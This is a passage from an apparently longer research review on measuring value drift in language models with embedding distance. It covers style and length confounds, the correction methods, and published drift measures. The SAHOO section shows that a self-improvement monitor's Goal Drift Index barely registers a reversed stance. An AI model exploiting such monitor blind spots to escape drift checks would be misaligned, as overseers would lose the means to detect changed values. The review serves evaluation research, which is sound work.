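Even characters without meaning can affect an embedding. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) tested embedding models on single words with and without a space before or after them, using benchmarks of word similarity. Some models scored the same in every condition, but with others, adding spaces raised or lowered the score, by as much as 0.21 in one case. Whether bullet points, headings and bold text affect the embedding of a whole answer probably also depends on the embedding model, and on whether software removes the formatting marks first.

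An evaluator can measure the effect of formatting alone by taking answers from the old version, embedding each one with and without its formatting marks, and computing the distance between the two embeddings. The same method works for a stock opening or a closing disclaimer. If these distances are as large as the drift score, the score cannot support a claim about values.

### Why updates change several of these at once

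Each language model has its own formatting habits, which go together with differences in tone and detail. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the text of chatbot answers with "xxx", keeping only the formatting, and found that the patterns of bold text, headers and lists differed between models. ChatGPT tended to use headers and to put key points in bold within numbered lists, while Claude used plainer lists. The study also describes ChatGPT's answers as more detailed and descriptive, and Claude's as more direct and condensed.

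Some of these links are mechanical. A list makes room for more points than a single sentence, and a warm opening or a disclaimer adds words. Training can create other links. When developers fine-tune a model on new examples, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, the model can learn the length, tone and layout of those answers along with their judgements.

If every new answer is longer, more cautious and more favourable to a policy than every old one, an evaluator cannot tell from those answers alone how much each change contributes to the embedding distance. The evaluator also needs texts in which length, tone and position vary independently, such as old answers that someone has lengthened without changing the position they take.

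### When manner is part of the value

Some changes in tone reflect changes in values. A model may start adding "but thoughtful people disagree" to its answers about euthanasia because the phrase was common in its new training examples. Or it may attach more importance to the possibility that it is wrong, and so advise people to wait, consult someone else or decide for themselves. The added words could be identical in both cases, but only the second is value drift. Hedging and changes in judgement can also occur together, as they did for Claude Opus 5 in Vasilyev's study.

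To tell whether new hedging reflects a habit of phrasing or a changed attitude to uncertainty, an evaluator can check where it appears. A model that also hedges about whether 17 is a prime number has probably acquired a habit of phrasing. The evaluator can also test choices directly, for instance by asking the model whether to act now or pay for more information first. If the new version chooses more information more often, given the same facts and costs, its attitude to uncertainty has probably changed.

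A model's responses may become warmer because it gives the same advice in gentler words, or because it leaves out unwelcome facts. The second change would mean that the model now puts kindness ahead of honesty.

An evaluator who removes hedges and warm phrases to control for style assumes that they don't express values. The evaluator should decide how to treat them before seeing the results, and can report their frequency separately from the drift score so that the information isn't lost.

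### Comparing answers of similar length

Liu and Shu corrected for length by sorting comments into five bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They calculated the mean cosine within each band and gave the five results equal weight. With DeBERTa, the difference between the two political groups fell from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations of the monthly scores and was no longer statistically significant. It fell from 2.63 to 0.44 with BGE and from 0.67 to 0.08 with mpnet.

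They also used the bands to measure the squared distance between the centroids of left-leaning and right-leaning comments. This is the same quantity as the corrected drift score, so it measures drift more closely than the mean cosine within a group does. In AskConservatives, the distance fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. A placebo that kept only the lengths gave less than 0.001, so length could not explain the fall. The two sides wrote comments of similar length, so length could have had little effect on the distance.

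An evaluator with many answers to each question can correct for length by comparing old and new answers only within the same length band. The evaluator should weight the bands the same way for every update. A placebo test is also possible. The evaluator selects old answers to the same question whose lengths match those of the new answers, then computes the drift score between these and the remaining old answers. If this score is about as large as the real one, length and the features that accompany it could explain the apparent drift.

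Banding, which compares only answers of similar length, controls for word count but not for tone, formatting or the number of ideas. It can also hide a change in values that affects length. For example, the old version might give twenty long answers to a question, and the new version might give twelve long answers and eight short refusals. The comparison drops the refusals because no old answers are of similar length. The remaining twelve answers may look unchanged even though the refusal rate has risen from 0 to 40%. The evaluator should therefore report how many answers had no match and what they contain.

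In the most extreme cases, no old and new answers match in length. GPT-4's answers to Chen and colleagues' questions about prime numbers shrank so much that hardly any old and new ones could have fallen in the same length band. Cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one would always produce a pair, but it could remove a verdict at the end.

### Fixed answer formats

Researchers can also prevent most differences in length, layout, openings and disclaimers by requesting a fixed format, such as one plain sentence of at most 25 words that gives a verdict and a reason.

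Models do not always follow such instructions completely. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that instructions to write ordinary prose suppress most markdown, including bullet points, but leave many em dashes. It suggests that the dashes are left over from habits the models learned from text with a lot of markdown. An update can also make a model better or worse at following the requested format, which would make the old and new responses differ for reasons unrelated to value drift.

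A short format leaves little room for exceptions, competing considerations or a refusal to choose. It could hide a change in how a model ranks two values if the verdict stays the same. Restricting the answer to "yes" or "no" removes nearly all style, but the model's preference for one of the two words can affect the result, as in Huang's study. This restriction also makes embeddings unnecessary, since the evaluator can count the changed answers.

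Answers in a fixed format may also differ from what users normally receive. Collecting fixed-format and free answers from each model version would show whether a change appears in both. If only the free answers differ between versions, the cause is more likely to be style, though it could also be a change in reasons or caveats that the fixed format excludes.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

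An evaluator can instead let the model answer freely, then have a second language model rewrite the old and new answers in the same neutral style before embedding them. The second model can remove greetings, formatting and emotional language and bring the answers to a similar length. In the earlier example with shares for topic, stance and style, removing the style part would leave a distance of about 0.044 for a reversed stance and zero for a change of style alone, so the reversed answer would correctly be farther from the original.

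It is hard to get the rewriter to leave the position intact. Adeola warns that the generated dataset may contain accidental factual changes and invented additions, which people did not check for. Foland reviewed every paraphrase by hand and found them all acceptable, but many of the ones meant to be concise were longer than the original. Moral answers may be harder to rewrite faithfully than factual paragraphs, since removing "usually" can turn a rule with exceptions into an absolute one.

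A neutral rewrite can also erase a change in how the model treats uncertainty. If the old answer is "She should report it" and the new one is "She should probably report it, though I am not certain", a rewriter that treats hedging as style could give both the same wording. Telling the rewriter to preserve every qualification would keep this information, but it would also keep hedges that are only habit.

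The evaluator should use one fixed rewriter for both versions and not tell it which version wrote each answer. Rewriting the same answer several times shows how much noise this step adds. People or another model should check a sample to confirm that the rewrites keep the verdict, reasons and caveats. Rewriting gives up much of the simplicity of embedding distance, because the result then depends on a language model that interprets the answers, much as a judge would.

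### Removing style from the vectors

The remaining approach changes the embeddings instead of the texts. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for removing a labelled feature, such as gender, from embeddings while changing them as little as possible. No classifier based on a weighted sum of an embedding's entries can then detect the feature. The method could also remove a feature of style, given labels such as "warm" and "neutral", or "markdown" and "plain text".

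*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used this method to remove information about a text's source or language. Without the correction, newspaper articles and summaries of US congressional bills tended to form separate clusters even when they concerned the same policy area. With MiniLM, the correction raised the share of texts that matched the most common policy area in their cluster from 0.35 to 0.51, and it also improved the results for the nine other embedding models. In one multilingual search task, it raised the share of correct first results from 0.18 to 0.83. It did not reduce performance on unrelated benchmarks.

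Fan and colleagues warn that the method can distort content that is correlated with the feature it removes. Suppose the training texts for a "warmth" direction include many warm answers that support a policy and many neutral ones that oppose it. The direction would then combine tone and stance. In an invented embedding with entries for topic, tone and stance, it might be (0, 0.8, 0.6). A pure change of stance is (0, 0, 1). Projecting out the warmth direction, which is the simplest form of removal, leaves

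(0, 0, 1) − 0.6 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (0, −0.48, 0.64)

The squared length falls from 1 to 0.64, so the correction removes 36% of the change in stance and makes part of the rest look like a change of tone. Using pairs of texts that give the same verdict and reasons in two styles avoids the correlation in the training texts, but it doesn't completely solve the problem if the embedding model itself mixes tone with stance.

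The labels also cannot be "old version" and "new version", although using them would be the most direct equivalent of removing a text's source. The method makes the average embeddings of two labelled groups equal, so the distance between the centroids of all old and all new answers would be zero however much the model's values had changed.

Removing a direction without labels is less reliable. When Liu and Shu removed the strongest direction from the DeBERTa embeddings, the estimated difference between the political groups ranged from 15.1 to −2.3 standard deviations, depending on the comparison's starting year. They found banding by length worked better.

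*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to train a network to divide embeddings of news headlines into content and style. The network could reconstruct the original embeddings from the two parts, but the "style" part mostly captured the sentence's grammatical structure, so changing it also changed the content. For example, a headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians".

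Adeola instead retrained the whole embedding model to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than near-copies with a changed fact. On DiSC, the average distance between different styles of the same content fell from 0.21 to 0.04. The model's tendency to rank longer rewrites lower also nearly disappeared. But the retrained model still placed the faithful rewrite closer than the near-copy in only 29% of cases, up from 0.4%.

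The retrained model was also worse at distinctions that a drift score depends on. Adeola trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of sentence pairs to tell whether the second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it. Its accuracy fell from 87% with the original embedding model to 70% with the retrained one. The retrained model also penalised omissions heavily. For one news summary that experts had rated fully consistent with its article, the distance from the article rose from 0.09 to 0.55. A language model that began giving shorter answers with the same verdicts could therefore appear to have drifted much further with the retrained embedding model than with the original.

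## How published drift measures have used embedding distance

Published studies have used embedding distance to measure drift in a model that repeatedly revises its own answers, in agents whose instructions and memories change, and in posts on a social network for AI agents. IBM offers a related metric to companies that run language models. None of these measures compares two versions of a model on a fixed set of moral questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about value drift.

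### SAHOO and the Goal Drift Index

*SAHOO* describes a way to monitor recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. In its experiments, the open model Qwen3-8B answered a task, received a new prompt based on an evaluation of its answer, and tried again, for up to 20 cycles.

After each cycle, the software compares the current answer with the first one. Comparing it only with the previous answer could miss a slow change that builds up over many cycles. If e₀ and eₜ are the embeddings of the first and current answers, then

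semantic drift = (1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)) / 2

Each embedding is the average of a network's token vectors, but the paper doesn't name the network, which makes the distances hard to interpret.

Semantic drift is one of four parts of a Goal Drift Index:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The distributional part also uses embeddings. It is the Wasserstein distance between the baseline and recent embeddings, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Embeddings thus account for 67% of the total weight. The other two parts compare formatting and vocabulary.

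The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. The semantic part cannot reach this threshold by itself, because it adds 0.38 times half the cosine distance. That is 0.19 for perpendicular embeddings and at most 0.38, for embeddings that point in opposite directions. In the earlier example with shares for topic, stance and style, a complete reversal of stance gave a cosine distance of 0.04. Through the semantic part, that reversal would add 0.38 × 0.02 = 0.0076 to the index, less than 2% of the threshold.

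The weights and threshold come from a calibration on 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations, although another passage in the paper mentions only six tasks. Experts labelled whether each response showed "substantial drift", and the weights and threshold were chosen to match those labels as closely as possible. The labels do not specifically record a change in values, since an expert could reasonably apply the same label to a program the model had rewritten from scratch.

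The paper treats the large semantic weight as evidence that departures from alignment come more from changes in meaning than from changes in vocabulary. But a weight also depends on the scale of the term it multiplies. The formula halves the cosine distance, and without that halving, a weight of 0.19 would have given the same index.

The main experiment used 63 programming problems, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The average index was 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness. Over the same cycles, the average quality score for programming rose from 0.672 to 0.795. A model that replaces a faulty program with a working one moves away from its first answer, so some of the measured drift probably came from correcting mistakes.

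The truthfulness questions come closest to testing values, because the software also recorded when an answer broke rules such as not inventing facts. It recorded 170 violations there and none in the other two groups. The truthfulness group also had the highest average index, but it was only 0.024 above the mathematics group's, and the standard deviation between tasks was about 0.12. A better test would be whether individual answers that broke a rule had moved farther from the first answer than those that didn't, but the paper doesn't give this comparison.

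The results are also inconsistent about how long the process ran. The share of tasks that converged, meaning their quality score stopped changing, is 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another. The reported count of 173 out of 189 tasks matches the higher percentage, but a figure caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge, which matches the lower one. It is unclear whether most tasks stopped after about eight cycles or continued to the limit of 20, and therefore how much revision the average index covers.

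### Restoring an agent's original instructions

Some AI agents can edit a file that describes their character and how they should act. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) asked whether restoring the original file also restores the original behaviour if the agent keeps memories from when the edited file was in use.

A pilot experiment used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ten ambiguous security problems, such as when to disclose a data breach. It had four conditions:

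- Control: the original description, which told the model to acknowledge uncertainty.
- Edit only: a new description, which told it to be direct and avoid excessive caveats.
- Edit and memory: the new description plus 50 short technical questions and answers as memory.
- Reverted: the original description, with the memory still in place.

Each model answered every problem three times in each condition, which gave 240 answers in total. Tallam embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and measured each answer's cosine distance from the control answer to the same problem in the same run.

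| Model and condition | Mean distance from control | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, control | 0 | 1,580 |
| GPT-4o-mini, edit only | 0.153 | 508 |
| GPT-4o-mini, edit and memory | 0.196 | 318 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reverted | 0.149 | 575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, control | 0 | 1,726 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, edit only | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, edit and memory | 0.184 | 818 |
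| Claude Haiku 4.5, reverted | 0.145 | 1,143 |

To estimate how much of the change survived, Tallam divided the distance in the reverted condition by the distance in the edit-and-memory condition. A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the description had brought back the original answers, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it had not reduced the distance at all. The average ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For both models, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 0.30, the threshold Tallam had set in advance.

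The control has a distance of zero only because Tallam compared each control answer with itself. Tallam therefore reports no noise floor, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. If neither the new description nor the memory had any effect, the answers in all the other conditions would still differ from the control by about the noise floor. The ratio would then be close to 1, which would look like complete persistence.

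The changed conditions in this pilot clearly affected the answers, since their lengths changed so much, but the noise floor could still inflate the ratio. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio of the mean distances is 0.149/0.196 = 0.76. If two control answers were typically 0.10 apart (an invented figure), subtracting that floor would lower the ratio to 0.049/0.096 = 0.51. The real floor can be estimated from the pilot's data, because each model answered every problem three times in the control condition.

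Differences in answer length are a further problem. GPT-4o-mini's average answer fell from 1,580 characters in the control condition to 318 with the new description and memory. Tallam also measured how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and recognised that length affects this measure. He gave more weight to the embedding results because he considered cosine distance "length-invariant". But cosine distance is invariant only to the length of the vectors, not the length of the texts. Foland, using a different embedding model, found that summaries a quarter as long as the original were typically farther from it (0.26) than any answers in the pilot were from the control.

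For both models, the shorter a condition's answers were, the farther they were from the control. This could explain a result that Tallam found surprising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, restoring the original description left the answers farther from the control (0.145) than the edit alone had (0.130). The reverted answers were also shorter, at 1,143 characters compared with 1,530.

Three conditions per model are too few to show that length caused the differences, and length cannot explain all of the distance. In the edit-only condition, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were only 11% shorter than the control answers but still 0.130 away from them. This distance could reflect different advice or a different tone, or it could be mostly the noise floor.

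Tallam concludes from the pilot that some change remains after the description is restored. He does not conclude that the memory causes it, because any change to the text a model receives might alter its answers. The memory items were also short, so the model may just have copied their style. He planned a larger study of 2,700 answers that would compare answers of similar length and, in one condition, replace the memory with irrelevant text of the same length.

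The planned study would also include a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. The model would then receive the same input as in the control condition, so the distance between the two sets of answers would directly measure the noise floor. Tallam expects this distance to be zero or nearly zero, but it may be larger, since Nicholson found that GPT-4o-mini often varied its answers to identical prompts even at temperature 0.

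In a separate experiment, Tallam used a measure closer to values. GPT-4.1 rated answers by GPT-4.1-mini from 1 to 7 for how strongly they favoured quick, decisive action with few caveats. The average was 2.0 in the control condition, 7.0 with a new description and memory, and 5.4 after restoring the original description. A higher score could partly reflect a terser style, but it could also reflect a tendency to put speed ahead of certainty, for example when deciding whether to release an untested software fix. The experiment used different models, problems and descriptions from the pilot, and Tallam did not compute embedding distances for its answers, so it cannot show whether the distances correlate with the ratings.

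### Early and late posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents write posts, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part changes what the agents write. They selected agents with at least ten posts and split each agent's posts into an early and a late half. They embedded the posts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and measured the cosine distance between the centroids of the two halves.

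The drift was generally modest, and agents with more posts drifted less. Li and colleagues suggest that active agents settle into a consistent persona early, while results for less active agents may vary more because their samples are small. Small samples could explain much of the pattern, because the noise in a centroid distance shrinks as the number of texts grows. If the posts are independent, the noise is roughly proportional to 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 for an agent with ten posts and to 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 for one with 200. Active agents would therefore appear to drift less even if no agent had changed. A permutation test that shuffled the order of each agent's posts could separate real change from this noise.

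Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents moved in the same direction. They subtracted each agent's early centroid from its late one to get a drift vector, averaged these vectors across agents, and computed the cosine between each agent's vector and the average. Most of the cosines were close to zero, so the agents did not share a strong trend. Noise could have hidden a weak trend, because random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. On average, the agents also did not move closer to the centroid of all posts on the network.

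Two further tests compared the results with what chance would produce. In one, the researchers checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved towards its most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones. The results were almost the same when they randomly reassigned the popularity scores. In the other, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on, and the results were similar to those for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

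These distances depend heavily on subject matter because the agents chose their own topics instead of answering a fixed set of questions. An agent that switched from writing about software to writing about philosophy could drift far without any change in its values. Drift might be very small, however, if an agent changed its position on a moral question it kept writing about, or adopted the community's norms while writing about its usual subjects. The results are therefore better evidence that the agents' content stayed stable than that the community had no influence on their values.

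### Drift in a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) used embedding similarity in a simulation of companies' AI agents, covering 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance. Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 parts, including how agents use tools and how often they agree with each other. One part, with a tenth of the total weight, is the cosine similarity between outputs for equivalent inputs at different times, measured with text-embedding-3-large. The baseline for each workflow is its first 20 interactions.

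In the simulation, the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifted ones. These figures are projections from the simulation's assumptions, so they do not show that embedding similarity would predict failures of real agents. Some of the reported effects are also partly circular. Drifted systems needed about three times as much human intervention as stable ones, but the index itself includes the rate of human intervention.

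The group of measures that includes embedding similarity fell by 45% over 500 interactions, compared with 46% for the group that fell most. Rath suggests that embeddings may be less sensitive than human judges to subtle changes in meaning. The simulation cannot test this because it generated its own labels for correct answers and used no human judges. Rath gives an example of a subtle change that could matter for values: a financial agent gradually stops emphasising risks and starts emphasising opportunities. Reports from before and after this change would discuss the same investments in similar language, so the embedding distance between them could be small.

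### Drift that came from the test material

In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied Ada, an agent built on Claude Sonnet that receives a document of about 4,200 tokens describing its voice and 11 values. He tested whether the document loses influence as a conversation gets longer. To simulate long conversations, he filled the context with up to about 259,000 tokens of neutral bureaucratic text and then asked Ada three questions, 50 times each.

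Tanner recorded the first ten tokens of every answer, rather than an embedding, and measured how much these openings overlapped between questions, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This distance is zero if two sets of openings have the same distribution and is at its maximum if they share no openings. All three distances between questions were at the maximum without the added text, and some shrank by up to 4.7% with it. A summary of the three distances fell by about 1%, and its 95% confidence interval excluded the original value. Tanner at first took this as evidence that Ada was losing its identity.

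The added text, however, was a single repeated passage. When Tanner used varied text instead, the distances did not change up to 150,000 tokens. He concluded that repetition, not the length of the conversation, had caused the apparent drift. In a control without the identity document, the repetitive text had produced no change, so the effect had looked specific to Ada's identity. The control could not reveal the error because both conditions used the same repetitive text.

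The result with varied text is also weak evidence that Ada stayed the same. The distances stay at their maximum as long as the three questions never produce the same opening, however much the answers change.

Using embedding distance would not prevent this kind of error, because repetitive material in a prompt could change the topic, tone or length of the answers. An evaluator who tests a model after a long conversation should therefore repeat the test with several different conversations of the same length.

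### Routine monitoring

Companies can also use embedding distance for routine monitoring without making claims about values. IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric*, a documentation page updated in May 2025, describes a feature of its watsonx.governance software that reports the percentage of records that are outliers compared with a baseline. The feature covers tasks such as summarisation, question answering and content generation.

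The customer supplies embeddings of the baseline data. The software uses them to build an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The software also calculates cosine and straight-line distances, sets a threshold based on their spread, and counts records beyond that threshold as outliers.

This approach accounts for ordinary variation because the threshold comes from the data rather than a fixed idea of what counts as a large distance. A few unusual answers are also easier to notice in a percentage than in an average. If four out of 200 answers became outliers, the metric would be 2%.

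But a reversed moral judgement would not necessarily be an outlier. The metric measures how unusual an answer is compared with the whole baseline, not how much it differs from the old answer to the same question. An answer telling the nurse to stay silent could look normal if the baseline contained many similar discussions of hospitals and loyalty. IBM presents the metric as a way to detect changes in data, and embedding distance can support that claim much more easily than a claim about values.

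### Which measures claim to track values

The other measures vary in how closely their claims relate to values. The table also lists the evidence that could have served as an independent check.

| Source | What the measure is meant to show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *SAHOO* | Departure from intended goals | Rule violations, compared only as averages across task types |
| Tallam | Change in an agent's identity and behaviour | A judge's ratings of different answers |
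| Li and colleagues | Change in the content of an agent's posts | No measure of values |
| Rath | Departure from the original task | Simulated success rates |
| Tanner (no embeddings) | Loss of a specified character, including its values | The author's own quality ratings, which stayed at 5 out of 5 |
| IBM | Change in data | No measure of values |

*SAHOO* makes the strongest claim of the embedding-based measures, because it treats its index as a sign of alignment and uses it to decide whether self-improvement may continue. Tallam and Rath focus on identity and intent, which overlap with values but also include an agent's manner and competence. None of these studies tested whether answers with larger embedding distances also showed larger changes in values.

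Other researchers could still begin this test for Tallam's pilot, because he has archived the answers along with their embeddings from text-embedding-3-large and mpnet. A judge could rate how each answer balances speed against certainty, without knowing which condition produced it. Researchers could then compare changes in these ratings with the embedding distances, using only answers of similar length, and calculate the noise floor from the repeated control answers.

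## Moral directions and embeddings trained on values

Cosine distance measures how far an answer has moved, but not in which direction. Researchers have tried two ways to make embedding measurements reflect values more closely. One keeps the embedding model unchanged and measures movement along a moral direction, a line from texts about wrong acts to texts about right ones. The other retrains the embedding model on texts labelled for stance or values, so that differences in stance or values affect the distance more.

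### Computing a moral direction

An evaluator can compute a moral direction and use it to compare two versions of a model as follows:

1. Collect two contrasting sets of words or sentences, such as "ethical" and "morally upstanding" in one set and "unethical" and "ethically depraved" in the other.
2. Embed all of them and average each set, which gives r̄ for the "right" texts and w̄ for the "wrong" ones.
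3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1: m = (r̄ − w̄) / ‖r̄ − w̄‖.
4. Scale each answer's embedding x to length 1 and take the dot product: moral score = m · x.
5. Subtract the average score of the old answers from the average score of the new ones.

In an invented example, the three entries of an embedding stand for topic, tone and moral content. If r̄ = (0.7, 0, 0.4) and w̄ = (0.7, 0, −0.4), the difference is (0, 0, 0.8), and scaling it to length 1 gives the moral direction (0, 0, 1). The old answer is (1, 0, 0), so its moral score is 0.

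| New answer | Embedding | Cosine distance | Change in moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to texts about right acts | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Closer to texts about wrong acts | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.20 | −0.6 |
| More formal | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |

All three new answers are equally far from the old one, but the moral score separates them. The moral score works only if the contrasting texts differ only in moral content. If the "right" texts were also more formal, the direction might be (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the formal answer would gain 0.36 in moral score without its moral content changing.

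The change in average moral score equals m · (b̄ − ā), where m is the moral direction and ā and b̄ are the centroids of the old and new answers. This change is the component of the centroid difference along m, and the squared length of the full difference gives the corrected drift score. If the corrected score is 0.02 and the average moral score changes by 0.05, the moral direction accounts for 0.05²/0.02 = 12.5% of the corrected score.

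A signed score also needs no correction for the noise floor. When an unchanged model answers twice, the second answer is as likely to score higher as lower, so the differences average to zero. Distances are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way. In a finite sample, the average difference can still be above or below zero by chance, and the permutation test can check for this. But real changes in opposite directions can also cancel, as they can in the centroid distance, so the evaluator should also look at the spread of the scores.

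A general direction from wrong to right does not suit every question. In the nurse example, one answer is based on patient safety and the other on loyalty, but both use words about duty, so reversing the advice might hardly change the score. An evaluator could instead build a direction for this question alone, using sample answers that recommend reporting and others that recommend silence. Even then, a single direction may be too simple, since Blair and colleagues needed about 20 dimensions to predict people's votes as well as possible.

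### The Moral Choice Machine

Work on moral associations in sentence embeddings began with the Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch and colleagues introduced in 2019. It embeds a question about an act, such as "Should I kill people?", together with two opposite answers, and compares their cosines:

bias = cos(question, "Yes, you should") − cos(question, "No, you should not")

The program averages the result over ten phrasings, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". A higher value means the embedding model associates the act more strongly with "yes".

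*BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) repeated this with Sentence-BERT on 50 verbs with pleasant associations and 50 with unpleasant ones. The average bias was 0.041 for the pleasant verbs and −0.163 for the unpleasant ones. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the averages were much closer together, at −0.001 and −0.037, and zero did not mark the border between good and bad.

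The bias of each verb correlated with a second score at 0.88 under Sentence-BERT and 0.73 under the Universal Sentence Encoder. The second score, which the researchers had also used to choose the verbs, compares a verb's closeness to words such as "sunrise" and "vacation" with its closeness to words such as "cancer" and "poverty". Because this score comes from embeddings rather than human ratings, the correlation shows that two embedding methods score verbs similarly for pleasantness, not that the bias measures which acts are right. For example, "disorganise" received a lower bias than "poison".

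Schramowski and colleagues also fitted a moral direction, but they used principal component analysis instead of subtracting two averages. This method finds the line along which a set of points varies most, and here the points were embeddings of questions about acts ranging from smiling to murder. Projecting longer phrases onto this line gave mostly sensible results. "Kill people" fell at the immoral end, while "kill time" and "become a good parent" fell on the moral side.

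But "kill time" scored better than "help old people", and "be moral" scored only slightly better than "travel to United States". Travelling to Germany was scored as wrong. Schramowski and colleagues suggest this may come from historical texts in Wikipedia. If such associations carry over to whole answers, a model that began to mention Germany more often could appear to have become less moral.

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, built a fairness direction by adding up the differences between OpenAI embeddings of contrasting sentences, such as "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful" and "it was joyous" minus "it was sad". In a graph of sentence clusters, fair and unfair sentences formed two largely separate groups. The evidence is visual, and the paper reports no accuracy or correlation. Part of the separation may come from the method,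 which sorts sentences by fairness score before clustering them, so sentences with very different scores cannot end up in the same cluster.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) later compared such directions with human ratings. The study used sentences about 17 acts, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. Each sentence had four versions, with more grammatical errors in each. On average, 41 people rated each sentence for morality and another 41 rated it for grammar. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so an accurate moral score should vary with the morality ratings and not with the grammar ratings.

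A second set of sentences described the same acts in correct English and mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at one of four price levels. Cho and colleagues built moral, grammatical and economic directions from contrasting words and phrases, using embedding models from OpenAI (text-embedding-3-large) and Google (embedding-001). They measured each sentence's cosine with each direction. The table shows how these scores correlated with the human ratings and with the logarithm of the price.

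| Direction and embedding model | Human rating of morality | Human rating of grammar | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, OpenAI | 0.82 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Moral, Google | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| Grammatical, OpenAI | 0.68 | 0.14 | not applicable |
| Grammatical, Google | 0.59 | −0.09 | not applicable |
| Economic, OpenAI | −0.19 | not applicable | 0.27 |
| Economic, Google | 0.62 | not applicable | −0.13 |

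Cho and colleagues built the grammatical directions from phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written", but the scores mostly followed the morality of the act and hardly measured grammar. They suspect that such confusions arise because people use "good" for many kinds of value. An evaluator therefore can't tell what a direction measures from the words used to build it, and has to check it against ratings.

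The moral directions worked better, especially with OpenAI's model, where grammar had no effect on the score. With Google's model, sentences with better grammar tended to score as more moral. Cho and colleagues describe the results for the two embedding models as highly similar, but the difference matters for measuring drift. With a direction like Google's, an update that only improved a model's writing could look like a moral improvement.

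Grammar may rarely cause this problem, because current chatbots seldom write sentences like "I donating me kidney". The experiment did not test subtler improvements, such as clearer structure or a richer vocabulary. An evaluator can test their effect by polishing some old answers without changing the advice and checking whether the moral score rises.

The correlation of 0.82 also does not guarantee that the score would detect a small change. The 17 acts cover nearly the whole range from heroism to mass murder, whereas two versions of a chatbot usually give answers that differ much less. A score can rank extreme cases well and still miss the difference between "she should report it" and "she could report it".

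Cho and colleagues separately asked generative models to rate the same sentences. GPT-5.4's moral ratings correlated at 0.99 with people's, and those of the small open model Gemma 3 4B at 0.98. Neither model's moral ratings depended much on grammar, but several open models gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about wrong acts. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that contained the mistake "retirement saving".

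In three open models, the researchers also found moral directions in the internal activations and reversed each model's activity along them. This improved the models' ratings of grammar and price, so the moral information had been interfering with those judgements. The experiment is evidence about how these models work internally, but not about how well an embedding of their answers would measure their values.

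### Training an embedding model on stance

A stance-aware sentence transformer is an embedding model trained to separate opposing opinions. Training on pairs of texts about the same topic moves texts that agree closer together and texts that disagree further apart, as in Popat and colleagues' work with claims and comments.

The earlier example with shares for topic (88%), stance (2%) and style (10%) shows why this could help. Suppose training makes the stance part four times as long. Its squared length rises from 0.02 to 0.32, the total rises from 1 to 1.30, and the stance share becomes 0.32/1.30, or about 25%. Reversing the stance now gives a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.08 for a change of style. Making the stance part about 1.6 times as long would be enough to put the reversed answer further away than the restyled one. However, training may also lengthen any part of style that the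 embedding model mixes with stance.

When Sparacino and colleagues trained embedding models this way, one model returned almost none of the wrong-side arguments it had returned before, though its topic accuracy fell somewhat. But both this study and the one by Popat and colleagues compared texts with claims rather than old answers with new ones, so it is uncertain how well the training would work on long answers with many caveats.

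The distance in such a space still has no sign, because a move from support to opposition is as long as a move from opposition to support. An evaluator can add a sign by comparing each answer with two fixed statements:

stance score = cos(answer, "She should report it") − cos(answer, "She should not report it")

This is the Moral Choice Machine's formula with a model's answer in place of the question. It requires an embedding model that places the two statements far apart. An ordinary embedding model may place them very close together, and the score would then depend mostly on small, incidental differences in wording.

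### Embeddings trained on moral foundations

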